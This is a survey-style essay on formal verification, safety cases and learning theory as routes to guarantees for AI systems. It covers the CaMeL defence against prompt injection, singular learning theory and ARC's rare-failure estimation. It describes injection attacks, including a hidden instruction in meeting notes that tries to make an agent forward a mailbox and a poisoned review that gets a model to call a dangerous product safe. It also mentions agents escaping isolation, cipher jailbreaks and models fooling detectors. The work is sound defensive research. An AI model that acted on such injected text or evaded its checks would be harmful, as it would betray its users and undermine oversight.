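Even a proof is only as reliable as the software that produced it. One benchmark in the competition contained 50 questions with hidden counterexamples, so any proof a tool claimed for them was probably the result of a bug. One tool claimed proofs for 12 of these questions and another for 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found that the same input could break a property on one kind of hardware and satisfy it on another, because of differences in how the hardware rounded numbers. They want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

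### Harms without a distance

A certificate needs a set of permitted changes, and nobody has a satisfactory one for text. The competition included an attempt to define one for two small classifiers, one that recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and one for medical questions. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variations with the same meaning and used a language model to turn each variation into a point with 30 coordinates. They then drew the smallest box that contained these points. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gave the right label everywhere in the box.

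The winning tool settled all 1,080 questions, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. Each proof covers only sentences whose 30 numbers fall inside the box, so it may not cover another wording of the same user question. A counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs also cover only the small classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produced the numbers.

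Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It replaces the distance between inputs with a description of what the system could cause. A developer needs three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or that the probability of a violation is below a stated limit.

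The competition's control benchmarks are small examples of this. In one, a neural network steers a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. The specification uses a Lyapunov function, a number that resembles the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If the controller always reduces this number, the drone must settle. α,β-CROWN answered all 80 questions about whether the controller does so, proving that it does in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12.

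The same benchmark illustrates the main objection to the proposal. To make verification easier, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The proofs are about that network, so they apply to a real drone only to the extent that the network accurately predicts the drone's motion. No verifier can establish this accuracy from the mathematics alone. Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that a proof concerns symbols and that nobody can model systems such as the human body precisely enough, or measure their current state well enough, to prove strong claims about them.

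The specification raises a similar problem. "The assistant does no harm" is harder to write down than "the drone settles." A specification can fit every case its writers considered and still be wrong elsewhere, much as "go right" fitted the CoinRun training levels without being the intended goal. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the wrong standard.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the world model and specification are difficult, but reply that a world model need not be complete or exact. It can allow a range of possibilities wherever knowledge is uncertain, and the proof must then hold for all of them. For example, a drone's model could allow any wind up to 15 metres per second instead of predicting the wind. People can also inspect an explicit model, whereas the assumptions behind a set of tests often go unstated. If observations during use contradict the model, the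 system can switch to a simple fallback that engineers already trust.

These replies are strongest for machines with a narrow job. Allowing for more possibilities makes the model more likely to include the truth, but also makes the proof harder and may leave only very cautious behaviour. Ullrich and colleagues say that falling back from an AI system to a conventional one at safety thresholds works in many applications, but limits what the AI system can do. A fallback also may not be safe everywhere. Carchidi describes driverless Waymo cars stopping in San Francisco's streets in December 2025 when a power cut disabled the traffic signals, apparently overwhelming the remote operators meant to help. Stopping is sensible for one car, but many cars stopping at once can block the roads.

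Progress since 2024 has been mostly on narrow problems. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. In another benchmark from the 2025 competition, tools had to prove that safety constraints hold across the whole set of states a machine can be in, not just near a few examples. The winning tool settled all 12 questions, but each machine's state was only two to six numbers. A world model for an assistant that reads email and spends money would have to cover how people respond to the assistant, which is far beyond any of these examples.

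### Limiting what untrusted text can affect

Developers can get a useful guarantee against prompt injection with a much simpler world model, which need only describe the assistant's tools and where each piece of data came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called CaMeL.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, a conventional program that runs code. One model reads the user's request, but not untrusted text such as emails and web pages, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The other model reads the untrusted text and extracts information from it, but cannot use tools. The interpreter runs the program, records the source of every value and who may see it, and checks each action against security policies before performing it.

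Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The program opens the notes, uses the second model to extract the address and the name, finds the document and sends it. If an attacker has hidden an instruction in the notes to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger, that instruction does not change the sequence of steps, because the first model wrote the program before anything opened the notes.

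The attacker can still make the second model return the stranger's address as Bob's. But the interpreter has recorded that this address came from the notes and that the stranger has no permission to read the document. If a policy forbids sending documents to people who lack permission to read them, the interpreter stops the program or asks the user.

The National Cyber Security Centre observed that a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data. CaMeL puts that boundary outside the model, so its guarantee depends on the interpreter working correctly and the policies covering the actions that matter, not on how well either model resists manipulation.

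On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing email and bank accounts, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. This loss of seven percentage points is modest, given how easily Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had no guarantee.

The benchmark does not measure every drawback of the design. Someone has to write the policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start to accept them without reading. Some legitimate tasks also conflict with the design. If a user says "do whatever my manager's latest email asks", the first model cannot plan the steps without seeing the email.

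CaMeL also does not guarantee that the assistant's answers are true. If a user asks for a summary of a product's reviews, a hidden instruction in one review could make the second model describe a dangerous product as safe. The interpreter would not stop this, because no forbidden action takes place.

### Solving the failure or containing it

CaMeL solves prompt injection in the strongest of the three senses for the actions its policies cover, since it guarantees that those actions cannot occur. It makes the learning failure matter less by removing the second model's power to act. But that model is as easy to fool as before, and CaMeL neither explains why nor predicts how often an attack will succeed.

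This is enough for many uses. If a model cannot move money without a separate check, a bank does not need to know why the model treats data as instructions.

Containment works only when conventional software can detect the harm. Such software can check who is receiving a document, but it cannot check a neural network's diagnosis from an X-ray. Hospitals use the network because no conventional program can determine the right answer. Conventional software also cannot detect the harm when a jailbroken model explains how to make a poison, because the harm is in the text itself, and judging whether a text is harmful requires a learned model or a person. CaMeL also treats the model that writes the program as trusted. If that model had learned the wrong goal, the policies would block only the harmful actions that someone had anticipated.

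This division suggests using learned components for tasks that nobody can specify and conventional software wherever a rule exists. Carchidi recommends that the United States invest $1.5 billion over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, for safety-critical uses. Such systems could extend what software can check, but they would still need a reliable way to connect the rules to photographs and sentences, and a neural network usually makes that connection.

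### Combining proofs with tests

Since proofs cover only part of a system, a developer needs to combine them with other evidence. Industries where failures can kill people use safety cases for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case divides the overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

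The developer of an email assistant built like CaMeL might make the overall claim that confidential documents do not reach strangers. A proof could show that the interpreter never sends a document in breach of its policies, but not that the policies are right, so security experts would have to look for other ways a document could leave, such as a shared calendar entry. The developer would use tests to estimate how often the second model extracts the wrong document for a legitimate recipient, an error that no policy forbids. The developer could then check logs from the deployed system to see whether people use it as assumed.

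A proof can support a stronger claim than tests can. If testers make 300 independent attempts to cause a failure and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. An attacker who uses a new method may still succeed every time. A proof about the interpreter covers new methods too, but only if the real system matches the one in the proof. A safety case should therefore state what each proof assumes and give evidence for those assumptions. For example, the isolation of the agents that broke into Hugging Face failed, so a safety case that relied on it would have failed too, even if every later step had been proved.

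## Theories of deep learning: their record, and what safety needs from them

Where conventional software cannot detect a harm, developers would need to know what a model has learned and when it will fail. A theory of training might provide that knowledge, but older theory has a discouraging record. In practice, larger networks often do better on new data and gradient descent usually works, although classical ideas suggested that larger networks would fit their training data too closely and that gradient descent would get stuck at poor solutions. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, finds only a few theories that predict results far beyond the experiments behind them. The main examples are scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size, data and computation, and the theory of very wide networks.

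### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues from five lines of evidence that results like these are the start of a general theory. The paper calls this theory learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics. It would describe the course of training and predict aggregate quantities such as the loss, without tracking individual weights.

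1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. A deep network without activation functions, for example, learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and real networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones.
2. Very large networks become simpler in the limit. The gas law PV = nRT ignores individual molecules, and the theory of infinitely wide networks can likewise ignore individual neurons.
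3. Some measured quantities follow simple laws, including the scaling laws.
4. Theorists can work out how settings such as the learning rate should change with the size of the network.
5. Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

A law about curvature shows what such a theory can explain. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature s, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.02 and a curvature of 90, the factor is −0.8, so each step overshoots but ends closer. With a curvature of 110, the factor is −1.2 and the distance grows by 20% per step. The boundary between shrinking and growing is a curvature of 2/η, here 100. When researchers trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using all the training data at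 each step, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there. As with the scaling laws, the theory came after the measurement. Theorists have since explained that training does not diverge at that point because the overshooting pushes the parameters towards flatter regions. They still cannot explain quantitatively why the curvature of realistic networks rises.

### Tuning a large network on a small one

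The strongest practical result concerns the learning rate. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high makes training unstable. A company can try dozens of learning rates on a small network, but not on one that costs millions of dollars to train. With standard settings, it can't simply reuse the small network's best rate on the large one, because the best rate changes with a network's width.

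The reason is how a neuron adds up its inputs. Suppose a neuron has n inputs of size about 1. Its initial weights are random and have size about 1/√n, so the products of inputs and weights partly cancel and their sum also has size about 1. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects add up. Many optimisers move every weight by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step, which can change the sum by about nη. With η = 0.001, that is 0.26 for a network of width 256 and 4.1 for one of width 4,096. Dividing the wider network's learning rate by 16 brings its change back to about 0.26. Maximal update parameterisation makes the appropriate correction for each layer.

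Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this on transformers of different widths. The best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under standard settings, but stayed nearly constant with the corrections, so a developer could find it on a narrow network using less compute.

The calculation above shows that the rule of thumb needs little theory. The mathematics of infinite width adds a classification of all the possible corrections. Corrections that let the network learn without diverging lead to one of two kinds of training. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network's internal features stay almost as they were at random initialisation. In rich training, the features adapt to the data, as most tasks require. Maximal update parameterisation is the scaling that achieves rich training.

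Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this theory describes a limit and does not fully explain how well the method works at the widths people use. It still makes a prediction about networks that nobody has trained yet. But that prediction is about how to reach a low average loss, and a network with a low average loss can still have a robust error close to 100%, as in the example with 10,000 weak features.

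### What learning mechanics leaves out

Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory favours accurate average-case predictions over worst-case bounds. They hope it will give safety research rigorous foundations, but none of their ten open problems is adversarial robustness or distribution shift. Two are relevant to safety, though: the structure of natural data, and whether training favours simple functions in some precise sense. The others include predicting the exponents of scaling laws, eliminating settings that developers now tune by hand, and explaining why some optimisers work better than others.

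They also expect the theory to break down in "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and they accept this limitation to keep their account of the usual cases simple. That is reasonable for someone who wants to train networks efficiently, but it is a poor choice for security because an attacker can handcraft a special case.

Some sceptics point out that decades of work have not produced a theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues answer that large, successful networks are recent and unusually easy to measure, and that major sciences have generally taken decades to develop. Other sceptics consider solvable networks too primitive to explain a language model. Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories, such as the one for learning rates, are already useful. Still others care about a model's behaviour rather than its weights. For them, Simon and colleagues compare learning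 mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a trained network) to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, with biology connecting the other two. Finally, they accept that AI systems might understand themselves before people do, but argue that human oversight would still require a theory that people can follow.

These answers make it plausible that a theory will exist, but they are much weaker evidence that it will be useful for safety. Apart from the rules for scaling settings, most of the successes explain patterns that experimenters had already found. A finished learning mechanics would also describe aggregates, so an auditor could not use it to find out what a particular network had learned. Two networks could have the same size, loss and curvature, but only one might become dangerous when some condition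 of its training stopped holding. Simon and colleagues leave such questions to mechanistic interpretability, which they describe as still largely qualitative.

### Whether the missing theory is about data

Another objection is that theorists are studying the wrong thing, because the important structure may lie in the data rather than in training. Their mathematics of training has become sophisticated but explains little about the most capable language models. The no-free-lunch theorem also supports this objection, since it implies that a model can generalise only if new tasks share some structure with the old ones.

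In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) observes that one architecture trained on different data sets produces completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often develop similar internal representations. He also points out that alignment methods are mostly ordinary training methods with different data. For example, pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word of web text, and one form of safety training teaches it to predict the next word of replies that show good behavior.

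But the no-free-lunch theorem is equally a reason to study the learner. A program that only memorised its examples would not generalise from any data set, however well structured. Min and Vidal made a fragile network robust by changing its activation function and keeping the same data. The maze agent of Langosco and colleagues favoured colour over shape, although both fitted its training equally well. The failure of one kind of theory is also only weak evidence that another kind would succeed. Simon and colleagues want theory to cover both the data and the learner, which seems right, since the data determine which rules fit and the learning algorithm determines which of those rules the model learns.

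### Measuring how much room a solution has

Singular learning theory addresses that choice between rules. It builds on work by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, and its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Take the parameter setting with the lowest loss in some region, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε, leaving aside logarithmic factors,

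V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

where c is a constant. Suppose there are two parameters and the extra loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings within ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If w₂ has no effect on the loss, they form a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller leaves a hundredth of the disc but a tenth of the strip.

A low coefficient therefore means that many neighbouring settings do almost equally well. For instance, if the input to a ReLU neuron is always negative, the neuron always outputs 0, and changing the weights applied to its output has no effect. Hoogland interprets the coefficient as a measure of the complexity of the algorithm the network has learned.

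The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all parameter settings and updates it on n examples. This learner favours the region with the lowest value of

F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. Suppose one region has L = 0.11 and λ = 10, and another has L = 0.10 and λ = 100. The learner prefers the simpler region until it has seen about 104,000 examples, and then switches to the more accurate one.

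The same idea helps explain why large networks do well on new data. Classical theory in effect sets λ to half the number of parameters and predicts an excess loss of about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. For a billion parameters and a million examples, the prediction is 500, which is far too high. The actual λ can be much smaller, because many directions in parameter space barely affect the loss.

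The most interesting case for safety is when two rules fit the training data equally well, such as "safe" and "saferous" (safe only while some condition of training holds). The preference between them then depends on λ. If their coefficients differ by 1, the rule with the lower coefficient is favoured by about a million to one after a million examples, ignoring constant factors. Unlike the fixed handicap for longer programs in Solomonoff induction, this preference grows with the amount of data, even though the data contain no evidence about which rule the developers intended. This would be reassuring if the safe rule always had the lower coefficient, but if the dangerous rule has it, collecting more of the same data strengthens the preference for the dangerous rule.

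Real networks learn by gradient descent, which may not end up where the Bayesian learner would. Hoogland acknowledges this gap and treats the theory's predictions as hypotheses to test on real networks. One test looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. It measured how giving one piece of text slightly more weight affects each head's sensitivity, which is the average rise in loss when the head's parameters change slightly. Apart from a nearly uniform pattern, the main pattern in these measurements separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. This circuit helps the model continue repeated sequences, such as by predicting "Lovelace" after "Ada" when the text has already mentioned "Ada Lovelace".

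The measurements evidently pick up real structure inside the network, but this test did not involve predicting a failure. They also describe only the first-order effect of a shift in the data, such as slightly more code and slightly less Wikipedia text. Hoogland hopes that a few higher-order corrections will be enough for larger shifts, as they often are in physics. A request in cipher, after safety training that contained no ciphers, is a much larger shift than any he analyses.

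### Estimating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on ways to estimate the probability of events too rare to find by testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains the purpose with a version of adversarial training. A detector classifies each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. One process searches for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes more likely, while another trains the model to make them less likely. Both require an estimate of the current probability, and random testing provides almost no information about an event that occurs once in a trillion inputs.

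Knowledge of the model's structure could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately. This estimate relies on the conditions being independent. If the first condition always caused the other two, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

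*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested two approaches on small transformers. One searched for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrected the estimate for the search's bias toward those inputs. The other fitted a distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolated to the rare output. Both did better than plain random sampling, but extrapolating from internal scores did not yet do as well as searching.

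*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) addresses a simpler problem, estimating the average output of fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The algorithm calculates averages and correlations for a whole layer, applies the next layer's weights, and repeats this until it reaches the output, without ever running an input through the network. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), about 0.40. After the first layer the distributions are no longer exactly Gaussian, so the algorithm also tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure the deviation.

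They proved that for a network of width n and fixed depth, their best algorithm can reach a given small average error with about 1/n of the computation that sampling needs. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With a width of 256 and four hidden layers, the method was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

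For rare events, Wu and colleagues gave the method about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. It estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would have only about a 1% chance of producing even one such event.

These networks have more than 300,000 weights, but the weights are random, so the networks have learned nothing. Training creates structure that the method does not track. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks, including one with 432 parameters. ARC would regard merely matching sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection as "a major research breakthrough". ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the analysis after each step of training,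 which ARC expects to be much harder.

If ARC succeeds, developers could train a model to avoid a catastrophe that never occurs in its training data. Wu and colleagues showed that such training is possible in a toy case, where they used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

Even success would not give a worst-case guarantee. An estimated probability depends on a stated distribution of inputs, and an attacker can choose an input that is very unlikely under that distribution. The scheme with the detector searches for worse distributions during training, but this reduces the problem only as far as the search succeeds. A sufficiently capable model might also fool the detector.

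### Guarantees for agents that cannot undo a mistake

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, works in the opposite direction. In her learning-theoretic agenda, she starts with the guarantee an agent should have and looks for learning algorithms that can provide it. AISI includes several problems from her agenda in its own research agenda.

Part of this work uses online learning, which replaces the training distribution with an adversary who chooses inputs one at a time and reveals the right answer after each prediction. Suppose one of 1,024 known rules is always right. A learner that follows the majority of the rules that have been right so far makes at most ten mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of them. The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. Kosoy's ambiguous online learning lets the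 learner give several possible answers instead of one. AISI asks whether a corresponding dimension for deep networks would predict their resistance to jailbreaks.

Even if an algorithm makes a limited number of mistakes, the first one can be fatal. For example, an agent might have to press one of two buttons, one of which permanently shuts down a power station. If nothing indicates which is which, every algorithm has a 50% chance of losing all future reward, because the agent can only find out by pressing one. AISI asks for an algorithm whose average regret still shrinks towards zero when the environment contains such traps and does not match any of the agent's hypotheses. The two-button example shows that any theorem guaranteeing this must also assume that the agent can recognise traps in advance or get help from someone who can.

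Kosoy's infra-Bayesian learners address the problem of missing hypotheses. They use sets of probability distributions instead of a single distribution, and plan for the worst member of each set. The aim is a guarantee that holds even when the agent can only partly describe its environment.

A result of this kind would cover more than one from any other programme here, because it would apply to the consequences of an agent's actions over time, but it is also the furthest from practice. AISI wants a simplicity-based prior that would let a computer plan in a reasonable time, so that proofs apply to systems that can run on real hardware rather than to idealised ones such as Solomonoff induction. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this question or on the problem of traps.

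Other questions on AISI's list are closer to current failures. How much harm could a system's mistakes do, given a limit on the attacker's power? After someone discovers a prompt that breaks a deployed model, how much extra data would provably rule that prompt out? How many malicious examples does a prompt injection need to reach a given success rate? An answer to the second question would let developers calculate how much data to add, whereas now they usually retrain the model and hope the prompt stops working. The list is a research plan and offers no guarantees itself, but AISI's Alignment Project helped fund the work on random networks.

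### What a theory would have to deliver

A chatbot should refuse to help anyone make a poison. To predict whether it will keep refusing after release, a theory would have to supply four things.

The theory would need a description of the real training data, including any conditions that held throughout safety training, for example, that every harmful request was in plain English. Researchers know some general regularities of natural data, such as the relative frequencies of words, but they cannot tell from these which dangerous rules are consistent with a set of refusals. Nguyen notes that there is no generally reliable way even to tell when an input lies outside the training distribution.

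A theory would then have to predict which rule training selects from those that fit the data. The proofs about two-layer networks do this for artificial data, and singular learning theory does it for an idealised learner. For a chatbot, the prediction would have to account for the optimiser its developers actually use and everything the model learned in pretraining.

The model may learn the intended rule and still break it occasionally, so the theory also has to bound rare failures. An accurate estimate of how often the model fails on random inputs is a start. If attackers can choose the inputs, the theory must either bound failures on those inputs too or show that finding an input that causes a failure would take too much computation.

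Finally, someone has to state what the developers wanted, because this cannot be derived from the mathematics of training. AISI points out that human values concern things a model never observes directly, such as suffering, and asks whether the available data could ever identify the intended reward. If not, upper and lower bounds on that reward might still be enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

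No current programme provides all four for a deployed language model, but a partial answer could still be useful. If developers knew which conditions held throughout safety training, they would know what to add, even if they could not predict the effect exactly. Some approaches also don't need all four. Guaranteed Safe AI, for example, needs no account of how training produced the system it verifies.

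### The lesson of the steam engine

Advocates of theory often compare deep learning to the steam engine, which people built and improved by trial and error before thermodynamics explained it. In Hoogland's account, a boiler exploded on a steamboat in Norwich in 1817 and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests before use, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. It also saw a need for research into how gases behave at higher pressures. Thermodynamics followed decades later, and Hoogland argues that AI needs a similar advance before developers push it into more extreme conditions.

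The history supports the hope that a technology can lead to a science, but engineers also made boilers safer without such a science. A safety valve opens at a set pressure, whatever caused the pressure to rise. Similarly, CaMeL blocks forbidden actions without explaining why a model attempts them. Nguyen cites medicine as another field that achieves reliable results with only a partial understanding of the mechanisms.

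Engineers can also use thermodynamics to calculate the most work an engine can get from heat, based on averages over vast numbers of molecules, but that was not the committee's concern. Whether a particular boiler bursts depends on its weakest seam, so engineers still have to inspect it. Learning mechanics could similarly become an excellent guide to training networks without showing whether a particular network has a dangerous flaw.

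The comparison also makes practical safeguards look more promising than they are. An engineer can measure a boiler's pressure and limit it with a valve, but nobody knows of a single measurement that rises before a language model gives a dangerous answer. Unlike steam, attackers also change their behaviour in response to a repair, which is why most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed after passing their original tests.
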